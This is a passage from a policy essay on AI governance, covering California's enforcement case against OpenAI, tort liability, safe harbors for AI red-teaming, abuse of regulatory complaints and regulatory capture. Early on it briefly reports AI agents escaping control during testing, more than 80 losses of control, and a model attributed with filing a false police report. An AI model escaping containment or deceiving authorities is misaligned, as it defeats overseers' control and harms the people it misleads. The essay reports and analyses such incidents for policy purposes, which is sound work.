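It is less clear how OpenAI compares with other developers. The nonprofits' complaint attributes the false police report to an Anthropic model. OpenAI's attack was longer and better organized, and the victim had to tell the company about it, so there are good reasons to start with OpenAI. But OpenAI itself disclosed the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and Bonta can't know that its record is the worst unless he asks its rivals the same question. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that in late September he told an audience his team was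 "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also mentions broader monitoring of the industry.

The next steps will provide better evidence:

| What to watch | Ordinary enforcement | Selective enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | They get the same questions, and suits where the facts are similar | Only OpenAI faces demands, despite similar incidents elsewhere |
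| Settlement terms | Better containment, monitoring and disclosure | Favors unrelated to testing, such as jobs or changes to political answers |
| Counting violations | A stated method that would apply to any company | A number chosen to frighten OpenAI into settling |
| Timing | Steps follow incidents and refused requests | Steps follow OpenAI's lobbying or criticism of officials |

Settlement terms deserve particular attention because of an earlier deal. In October 2025, after reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, Bonta's office announced concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), OpenAI also committed to stay in California. That commitment helps the state's economy but has little to do with protecting a charity's assets. A similar promise in a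 settlement over escaped AI agents would suggest the state was using a safety case as leverage.

The penalty is also open-ended. If a court treated each Californian misled by OpenAI's safety statements as a separate violation, the penalty for a million users would be $2.5 billion. Vinyas also describes the orders California wants as somewhat underspecified, whereas some other states have asked for specific steps such as disclosing incidents. A vague order would let Bonta's successors decide what OpenAI must do.

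OpenAI can't use California's anti-SLAPP law here because the law exempts enforcement suits by public prosecutors. Arguing selective enforcement would also be difficult. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a criminal case, the Supreme Court required defendants to produce some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar people before the defendants could obtain government records to look for more. OpenAI would need information about its rivals' incidents, much of which they keep secret.

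A judge also needs to assess the state's complaint that OpenAI "stonewalled" its subpoenas. Vinyas calls the allegation damning if true, because OpenAI has publicly promoted transparency. But companies may object to subpoenas that ask for too much, as Encode did with OpenAI's. The court can compare what Bonta asked for with what OpenAI handed over.

### The case for broad liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under a negligence rule, a victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still impose a large risk on strangers. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm anyway, which would give it a reason to invest in safety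 research or delay a dangerous test. Mackenzie Arnold argued to a US Senate forum in 2023 that the opacity of AI systems also makes it hard for victims to prove fault.

Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose an escaped agent causes $5 million in damage during a test that had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected value of the larger harm is $10 million, so the developer would pay that amount on top of the $5 million in ordinary damages. The prospect of paying this would give developers a financial reason to take the larger risk seriously before a disaster happens.

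This addresses a gap in deterrence well, but it depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If a jury thought the chance was one in 100, the extra damages would be $1 billion. A claimant with a minor injury and an expert witness who gives frightening testimony could use that uncertainty to force a settlement. Courts would need to examine the estimate closely, perhaps with experts hired by neither side, and legislatures could limit these damages to listed kinds of catastrophe.

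Lawsuits can also be too slow. One reader replied to Vinyas that California's suit would probably not move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction. Liability can still influence a developer that expects to be sued, but it is a poor way to stop a test already under way.

### Safe harbors for developers and researchers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. A developer that joined voluntarily and met the standards would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Developers would know in advance what the law required, and a hostile official or claimant would find it harder to invent a new standard after an accident.

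A safe harbor for certified developers is only as good as the certification standard. Developers could shop for the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by a certified model might get no compensation. A weaker safe harbor would avoid the worst of these problems. Compliance could create a presumption that the developer was careful, which a victim could rebut with evidence that the developer knew of a danger or hid one. Compliance could also block punitive damages but still let victims recover ordinary compensation.

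Outside researchers have a stronger case for full protection because they usually have less money than the companies they test and their work benefits other people. AI companies' terms of service often forbid things safety testers need to do, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Hundreds of people signed a letter supporting the idea.

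In 2023 X, Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech there. X said the group had broken the site's terms by collecting posts automatically, and blamed it for millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The dismissal took eight months, and might have taken much longer in a state without such a law.

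A company's promise is also less secure than a statute, because the company can withdraw it after an embarrassing result. A legal safe harbor could cover anyone who tests a model to find a safety problem, avoids unnecessary harm to users, and reports dangerous flaws to the developer before publishing the details. It should name bias and dangerous advice as well as security flaws, which would close the gap in the Justice Department's policy on hacking charges. It should not protect extortion or theft of users' data.

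Developers reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers, especially when the test involves weapons. For those tests, the law could require advance registration with an independent body. Longpre and colleagues suggest independent review of decisions about researchers' access, so that a company can't protect only the testers who speak well of it.

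## Companies that use regulators and courts against their rivals

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its criticism. Companies also use courts and regulators against competitors. A company can benefit from filing a complaint about a competitor even if it expects to lose. The regulator has to read the complaint and the rival has to answer it, and if that delays the rival's product, the company that complained keeps its customers in the meantime.

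Suppose a company earns $2 million a day from a product and will lose half of that when a rival's version goes on sale. Delaying the rival by three months is worth about $90 million to the company. A complaint that the rival's product is unsafe costs $500,000 to prepare and has a 5 percent chance of causing that delay. Its expected value is $4.5 million, nine times its cost, even if the regulator is certain to reject it in the end. The complaint would be worth filing at any chance of delay above about 0.6 percent.

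The official who handles such a complaint may be entirely honest, so looking for an official's pretext won't reveal the problem.

### Petitions against generic drugs

The best measurements come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone can send the FDA a "citizen petition" asking it to take or refrain from an action, such as approving a drug. Makers of brand-name drugs have a strong reason to petition against approval of cheaper generic versions, because a brand loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share within a year of a generic going on sale.

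Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined the petitions from 2011 to 2015 that asked the FDA to act against a pending application for a generic. When the agency had granted part of a petition and denied the rest, they read the decision to see who had won on the substance. Brand-name companies filed 92 percent of the petitions. About 39 percent arrived within six months of the date when a patent or other exclusive right expired. The petitions that looked most like delaying tactics did worst:

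| Petitions, 2011 to 2015 | Share the FDA granted |
|---|---|
| All | 8% |
| Longer than average | 3% |
| Filed within six months of an expiry date | 2% |
| Decided on the day the FDA approved the generic | 0% |

Bayer filed a petition the day before the patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired. Teva filed eight to delay a generic version of Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug.

A high denial rate doesn't prove bad faith, since people often lose sincere arguments, and late filing can be innocent too. GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* describes a study of 158 petitions from 2000 to 2012, of which 38 percent arrived in the last year before the FDA approved the generic. The researchers accepted that some companies might have noticed a problem late, but noted that, according to the FDA, many petitions relied on data that had been available earlier.

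It is also unclear how much delay the petitions caused. The FDA told Congress that only six petitions since fiscal year 2008 had delayed approvals, holding up eight generic drugs for between 9 and 138 days. Carrier and Minniti consider the FDA's definition of delay too narrow. They found that the agency approved six generics on the same day it denied a petition about them, and another 17 in the same month. This suggests that it had been waiting to deal with the petitions, though it might instead have finished two reviews of the same science at the same time. Even a few delays can be expensive. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites an estimate by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, that four baseless petitions cost society $1.9 billion.

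Congress had tried in 2007 to stop the delays. It gave the FDA 180 days, later 150, to decide petitions against pending generics, and made petitioners certify that they had not held back their concerns. It also let the agency immediately reject a petition that was mainly meant to cause delay and raised no valid issue on its face.

After the 2007 law, brand-name companies' petitions against generics rose from 9 a year to 16. Petitions covered by the law later fell from 37 in 2013 to 17 in 2015, so the reform may have worked slowly, or companies may have switched to other tactics. Purdue got around the law's deadline by petitioning against a generic version of OxyContin in July 2012, filing another petition on the same subject in August and withdrawing the first in October. The FDA took 191 days to dispose of both.

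By 2016 the FDA had never used its power to reject a petition immediately. That is understandable, because an official who wrongly dismisses a safety warning will take the blame, while a delay hurts patients and the generic company. The agency later became bolder. It denied a petition from the drugmaker Par, citing an intent to delay, and referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Slams Citizen Petition*.

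### Copyright takedown notices

Complaints are more dangerous when they take effect before anyone has judged them. Under a 1998 US law, a website that promptly removes material after receiving a copyright notice avoids liability for it, so the safest response to a doubtful notice is to comply.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of these notices. The sample held about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013, according to *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, a Copyright Evidence database entry on an early account of the work. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that more than 28 percent were questionable. Nearly 5 percent targeted the wrong material, and another 24 percent had other problems, such as a possible fair use defense.

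Many of these errors came from automated systems that misidentified works, so they are weak evidence of malice. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also objects that a sample made up mostly of notices to Google can't represent takedowns in general.

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter reported in 2006 that 57 percent of the notices asking Google to remove search links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Their sample was only a few hundred notices from the early 2000s, and the share may be very different now that software sends most notices. YouTube reported that in the first half of 2021, over 8 percent of the videos people tried to remove through its public form were targets of abusive requests. The rate was far lower in the tools that YouTube opens only to vetted users.

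### Why sham litigation is hard to prove

US antitrust law usually lets a company sue or petition the government even if it wants to hurt a competitor, because the Constitution protects the right to petition. The exception is for shams. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), film studios had sued a hotel operator for renting videodiscs to its guests. The studios lost, and the hotel operator argued that their suit had been a sham. The Supreme Court disagreed and set out a test with two steps:

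1. The suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. Only then may the court ask whether the company was trying to harm its competitor through the legal process itself, whatever the result.

The order of the steps makes the test hard to meet. An executive's email admitting to wanting a delay doesn't matter if a reasonable lawyer could have thought the case winnable. The target also has to prove the rest of an antitrust claim, which often means showing that the other company has or could gain monopoly power.

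The test will be especially hard to meet under new AI laws. Courts have barely begun to interpret terms such as "systemic risk", so a company can defend almost any reading of them as reasonable.

Some courts use a looser test for a long series of filings and ask whether the company filed them without caring if they had merit. The Federal Trade Commission brought such a case against Shire ViroPharma in 2017, alleging that ViroPharma had made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits to protect Vancocin, an antibiotic. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the filings were shams, because the commission had sued under a provision that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and ViroPharma had stopped in 2012.

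The European Commission has had more success, fining Teva €462.6 million in October 2024 over its drug Copaxone, partly for spreading misleading information about the safety of a rival drug. Teva said it would appeal. EU law on abuse of dominance applies only to companies with a dominant position, so a smaller AI developer could spread similar misinformation about a rival without breaking that law.

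### Complaint rights in AI law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both give a company somewhere to complain about a rival, but neither lets it stop the rival's model just by complaining.

Article 89 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, lets a "downstream provider" complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the Act. Downstream providers are companies that build an AI model into a product, whether the model is their own or someone else's. Article 89 doesn't require a complainant to be a customer of the developer it accuses. On that wording, Google could complain about OpenAI. Article 85 separately lets any person or company complain to a national authority.

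A complainant under Article 89 must explain the facts and the suspected breach, but need not disclose that it sells a competing model. The Commission can respond by demanding documents or testing the accused model. Article 89 sets no deadline for dealing with the complaint, so the accused developer could have to tell customers for months that the matter is still open.

Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. A company can't issue an alert, though it could give a panel member selective evidence against a rival. The experts must be independent of AI companies and publicly declare their interests. The Act doesn't require an alert to name the outsiders who supplied its evidence, but this requirement would be easy to add.

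A company can send a tip about a rival to a state attorney general without any formal procedure. In December 2024, Meta wrote to California Attorney General Bonta asking him to block OpenAI's restructuring. Meta had an interest in slowing OpenAI down, but nonprofits with no competing product made similar objections. If a tip is false, the accused company will struggle to sue over it in California, because the state's anti-SLAPP law, which protects critics, also covers what a competitor tells a government agency.

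| Route | What has happened | What is only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Elon Musk and his companies have sued OpenAI repeatedly | A court order that keeps a rival's model off the market |
| Tip to a state attorney general | Meta's 2024 letter about OpenAI's restructuring | A rival's tip that leads to a penalty under SB 53 |
| Complaint under Article 89 | The right took effect in August 2026 | A developer's complaint that ties up a competitor |
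| Alert under Article 90 | The power took effect in August 2026 | An alert that relies on a rival's selective evidence |

### Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued over OpenAI's restructuring, accusing it of abandoning a promise to remain a nonprofit. After a three-week trial, a jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and on May 18, 2026 the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit and complained, correctly, that nobody had ruled on the merits (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

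OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor", Time (2026) reported. The remedies Musk sought could reflect a donor's sense of being cheated, a wish to hurt a rival, or both. He asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, which would not have enriched xAI. But he also wanted Sam Altman off the board, which could have disrupted xAI's strongest competitor just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The case went to a full trial, so OpenAI would have had great difficulty arguing that it was objectively baseless.

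In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a campaign of attacks that included a "fake takeover bid", and asked the court to forbid further unlawful attacks (OpenAI, 2025). The judge refused to dismiss the counterclaims that August, according to The American Bazaar.

xAI's own suit was weaker. It accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers to get at its trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, dismissed it in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to amend. She found that the complaint relied on speculation and at most showed that OpenAI had passively received information, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. In July xAI appealed and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees.

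Losing twice doesn't make the suit a sham, because a company that suspects theft often can't prove it without seeing the other side's files. Other companies bring such cases too. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July, and in October OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files to Apple (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

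In a third case, X and xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and chatbots. A judge in Texas let the case proceed in 2025 but said he was not ruling on its merits, CTV News reported. In September 2026, Musk's companies settled with Apple but kept suing OpenAI (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The court then refused to let OpenAI see the settlement terms (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

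None of these suits kept an OpenAI model off the market. OpenAI had to pay legal fees, its executives had to spend time on the cases, and the trial revealed private details such as its president's stake of about $30 billion. A drug petition can be worth far more to the company that files it, because the FDA can hold back a rival product. An AI law that required approval before release would make competitors' complaints just as valuable.

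### Making delay unprofitable without losing good complaints

Ignoring competitors' complaints would be a mistake, because competitors are often the best-informed complainants. Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission in 2009 that Google was pushing rival shopping services down its search results. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Even the FDA says many petitions raise real scientific or legal questions, such as how to test whether a generic drug works like the original (RAPS). In AI, few organizations outside the leading developers have the staff and computing power to test an advanced model thoroughly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results.

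The most useful safeguard is a rule that a complaint alone can't restrict a product. An official who sees an urgent danger could still act, but would have to make an independent finding and defend it. Honest complainants would lose very little. In the example at the start of this section, the rule would push the 5 percent chance of delay toward zero and leave the complainant with a $500,000 bill.

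Deadlines also help. If the regulator had to decide within 15 days, the expected value of the complaint would fall from $4.5 million to $750,000, barely more than its cost. Fifteen days may be too short to test a model, though. Companies can also prolong the delay by filing again, as Purdue's second petition shows. To prevent this, a law could treat repeated complaints about the same facts as one, with the deadline running from the first.

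Early screening works better if officials don't have to prove a motive. The FDA could reject a petition immediately only if it found that the petitioner mainly wanted delay, and for years it didn't use this power. An AI regulator could instead reject any complaint that lacked specific evidence, such as reproducible test results, and invite the company to refile once it had such evidence.

Companies that file complaints should also have to disclose any competing product and anyone who paid for the complaint. Officials would then know to ask for the raw data and not just the complainant's summary, though a bad complaint would be no less valuable to the company that filed it. Individual employees should be exempt, since disclosure could expose a whistleblower.

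Sworn statements have a poor record of preventing abuse. The sender of a US copyright notice swears only that they are authorized to act for the owner, not that the material infringes. The certification the FDA requires from petitioners did not stop late petitions either. A sworn statement would be more useful if it covered the facts themselves and the date the company learned them, because an investigator could check both against the company's records.

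Penalties for bad faith are difficult to set. A $1 million fine for the complaint in the example would leave an expected profit of $3 million, even if the regulator imposed it every time. A fine large enough to deter a rich developer could frighten a startup out of reporting a real danger. Regulators could fine only companies that knowingly submit false evidence, and base the amount on what the delay was worth to the company. In other cases, a company that files a baseless complaint could be required to pay the target's costs, as OpenAI wants xAI to do.

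## Regulatory capture: how AI companies influence the rules

A company that helps shape a regulator's rules can gain an advantage that lasts for years, while a complaint to the regulator might delay a rival for a few months. The company may not have to mislead anyone to shape the rules in its favor.

### How to tell capture from persuasion

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily" for the benefit of the regulated industry. A rule that raises prices may be worth millions of dollars to each of a few companies while costing each customer a few dollars a year, so the companies organize and the customers don't. In one of Stigler's examples, Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railroad station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more, and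 therefore competed with the railroads, to 7,000. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't affect how much it damages the road, so protecting roads doesn't explain the difference.

Later scholars described less obvious forms of capture. In information capture, companies control what an agency knows, for example by withholding data or sending so much technical material that only other well-funded groups can keep up. In cultural capture, officials come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its experts or belong to the same social circles. Neither form requires a bribe, and officials may not notice it happening.

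With definitions this broad, a critic can find capture almost anywhere. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. There is a defensible account of what the public interest requires, which other people can challenge.
2. Policy moved away from that baseline and toward what the industry wanted.
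3. The industry intended this shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

The standard is demanding because an agency that agrees with a company may simply have heard a good argument.

### When a strict rule helps a large company

Companies don't always want weak rules. A rule that costs every company the same amount can help a large company by hurting its smaller competitors more, a strategy that economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork:

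| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $5 million |
| Cost of compliance | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit after the law | $1.99 billion | A loss of $5 million |

The small developer closes. If half its business moves to the large developer, the large developer gains $25 million in revenue. If half of that is profit, it makes $12.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than its $10 million compliance cost. If ten such rivals closed, it would come out $115 million ahead.

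The strategy isn't always profitable. If two large developers split the business of a single small rival, each gains $6.25 million and pays $10 million, so neither should want the law. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the testing prevents any harm. A law can enrich a large company and still be worth having, so Carpenter and Moss ask for a public-interest baseline as well as a motive.

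### What researchers have found about AI

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews that January and February with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The experts most often described companies setting the agenda (15 interviews), lobbying or otherwise advocating directly (13), and influencing academic research (10).

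Most of the experts did not think US AI policy was captured at the time. They worried more about weak rules than about strict ones that shut out competitors, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, said barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The $10 million in the example would add only 1 percent to that cost.

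A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than anyone else. This firsthand account is useful, but 17 interviews can't show how common the tactic is. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and they gave interviewees a list of possible methods of influence before asking which ones mattered. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models. The interviews took place before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws.

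In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted methods of influence into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing". They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

The count is better evidence about news coverage than about capture. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around major AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Two researchers labeled each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

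Birhane and colleagues also count ignoring copyright or privacy law as a mechanism of capture. That may be serious misconduct, but a company that breaks a rule has not necessarily influenced the people who write or enforce it. They say their data can't show whether any mechanism changed a policy, so their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency goes further than their evidence. Their list of mechanisms is still a good guide to where investigators should look.

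*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the theory more directly. If companies capture agencies by supplying the evidence, their written comments on proposed rules should cite a lot of it. The study used an AI model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

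Companies that call for "evidence-based" policy put rather little evidence in their own comments. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so some companies may leave that work to their trade associations. The risk of information capture may also come more from particular organizations than from business as a whole. Tran and colleagues examined 779 commenters for self-citation and found that 38 of them, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of it.

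The result doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because it covers only public comments. A company can give an agency confidential test results at a private meeting, and a citation count would miss them. The researchers also did not measure whether the comments changed any rule.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI's spending grew from about $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's grew from about $280,000 to about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Industry also accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held that year.

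Campaign spending is larger. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

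These sums show that AI companies care a great deal about the rules, but not that they got the rules they wanted. The companies also spend some of this money opposing each other, so anyone who claims that "the industry" captured a law has to specify which companies wanted the change, since others may have paid to prevent it.

### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Some critics of AI safety policy say that large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, a 2025 article by Metcalf in *AI & Society* argues that safety regulation is especially vulnerable to this kind of capture. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the situation to old bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold more when the shops were closed. In this comparison, AI safety advocates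 are the Baptists, who can be sincere and still help a company that has other motives.

Anthropic faced this accusation in July 2026, during a dispute over open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using such Chinese models. Nvidia organized an open letter defending open weights. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed it after a few days but Anthropic did not, and Anthropic had never released an open-weight model.

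Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had criticized Anthropic's position. Bokhari (2026) accused the company of refusing openness and competition in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's own model, the company had argued much the same case as the letter.

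Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said a protectionist ban would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. But according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he also wanted mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed models, and measures to slow China's AI development.

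The denial addresses the claim about a ban but not the argument about rivals' costs. The same test can be much harder for an open-weight developer to pass. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and watch for misuse, while one that publishes its weights has to make the model itself safe, because anyone who downloads it can remove the outer safeguards. This difference makes open models riskier and also gives closed developers a commercial advantage.

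The letter's signers had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and startups save money by using them. Since both sides have financial interests, pointing to those interests can't settle the argument. A government could reduce the suspicion by paying for the tests itself and requiring them only for models above a published level of capability. Small developers with harmless models would then pay nothing, and dangerous models would be tested no matter who made them.

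### Or does safety talk keep binding rules away?

The opposite accusation is that companies use their safety work to avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point out that developers present their evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. Yet the same developers call the science of testing too young for detailed laws. In its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic called this a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

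Yew and Judge argue that the tests can have a political effect even if they work, because a government that is busy improving the science may put off writing the law. Still, companies can consistently say that the tests are useful now and that it is too early to base law on them. A rough warning sign may be good enough for a company deciding to be careful but not for a court deciding on a fine. The "too early" argument becomes suspicious if companies keep making it indefinitely.

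Yew and Judge's other example, which is easier to check, is Google's 2021 request that the EU leave open-source software out of the AI Act. Google said such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts many open-source systems, though not high-risk ones. The exemption also benefits universities and volunteer programmers.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar case. It sees the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with a federal institute in 2024 as a sign that officials had deferred to industry expertise. The agreements alone are weak evidence, because a government can't test unreleased models without the companies' cooperation. AI Now's stronger evidence is that many technology companies then fought SB 1047, which covered only a very narrow class of advanced models.

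The two accusations imply different behavior. If large developers mainly want to shut out rivals, they should support expensive rules that bind everyone. If they mainly want to avoid regulation, they should support voluntary commitments and oppose laws. The record up to 2025 and most of the interviews by Wei and colleagues fit the second accusation better. The record is more mixed in 2026, since Anthropic wants mandatory testing and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law.

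SB 53 doesn't fully fit either prediction. It created a legal duty to publish a safety plan, which the leading developers were already doing. One of the interviewees said in 2024 that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its own costs stay low while its competitors have to catch up. But SB 53 exempts developers below $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, so the competitors that have to catch up are also large. The law also stops a company from quietly dropping its plan when it becomes inconvenient, which voluntary promises could not do.

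### Testing New York's penalty cuts for capture

New York's RAISE Act is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million after the legislature passed the bill.

The hardest part is choosing the public-interest baseline. A reasonable starting point is a penalty large enough that a developer would lose more than it gains by hiding an incident. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million cap is less than an hour's revenue, too little to deter much. But the original $10 million cap was less than nine hours' revenue, so it might not have met this baseline either. Someone who fears abusive enforcement would choose a different baseline and welcome the lower cap.

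Penalties did shift toward what companies wanted, but other parts of the final Act went against their wishes. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although California allows 15 days in most cases, and it gave a state agency broad power to write further rules. A captured legislature would probably not have reduced the fine while giving companies a more powerful regulator.

Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, the bill's sponsor, shows that part of the industry was willing to spend heavily to punish him, but not that the campaign changed Governor Hochul's mind about fines. She had other possible reasons, including the White House's opposition to state AI laws and a wish to match California's $1 million cap.

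Capture is a plausible explanation, but this case does not meet the test for it because the baseline is disputed and nobody has shown that industry pressure caused the cuts. Better evidence would be a company draft that included the new figure before the governor proposed it, or records showing that her office changed its position after particular meetings.

### Remedies and how officials could misuse them

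Hardly anyone has tested remedies for regulatory capture in AI regulation, so most of the support for them comes from other fields or from reasoning about how they should work. Wei and colleagues call their own suggestions preliminary.

**Exempting small developers** removes the profit from raising rivals' costs. In the earlier example, the small developer would stay in business and the large one would have spent $10 million for no commercial gain. But a company with little revenue can still release a dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power or tested capability would cover that company, but developers may try to influence that threshold too. One interviewee described industry efforts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that it covered fewer models.

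Technical staff employed by the government would make regulators less dependent on what companies tell them. This is probably the most useful remedy, because it also protects companies from officials' mistakes. An engineer on staff could have corrected the Pentagon official who thought Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Governments have to pay these staff properly, though. Some technical advisers in Congress have held positions that industry helped to fund, which gives companies a way to influence the advice.

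**Cooling-off periods** stop officials from moving straight to a company they regulated. Such moves are a realistic concern. A 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. In AI, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for looser rules in the EU's AI Act. A long ban would make it harder to hire regulators, because few people understand frontier models and many of them expect to work in industry again. A ban of a year or two on lobbying one's former agency would address the worst conflicts while leaving former officials free to take other jobs.

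Disclosing companies' contacts with regulators is inexpensive, and researchers need these records to trace a company's influence on a rule. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure would be enough, and one thought that publishing records of lobbyists' meetings would help slightly. Disclosure would also help against abusive enforcement, for example by showing that a rival had called an official the week before an investigation began. The duty to disclose should fall on officials and paid lobbyists, because extending it to everyone who speaks to a regulator could expose whistleblowers and give a hostile official a list of critics.

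**Funded public-interest participation** pays for people to take part who would otherwise be absent. California's utilities regulator already requires utilities to cover the costs of consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied suggest that civil society groups would bring useful evidence, though those groups commented without such a program. Funding would probably help more before officials have a draft, when companies have the most access.

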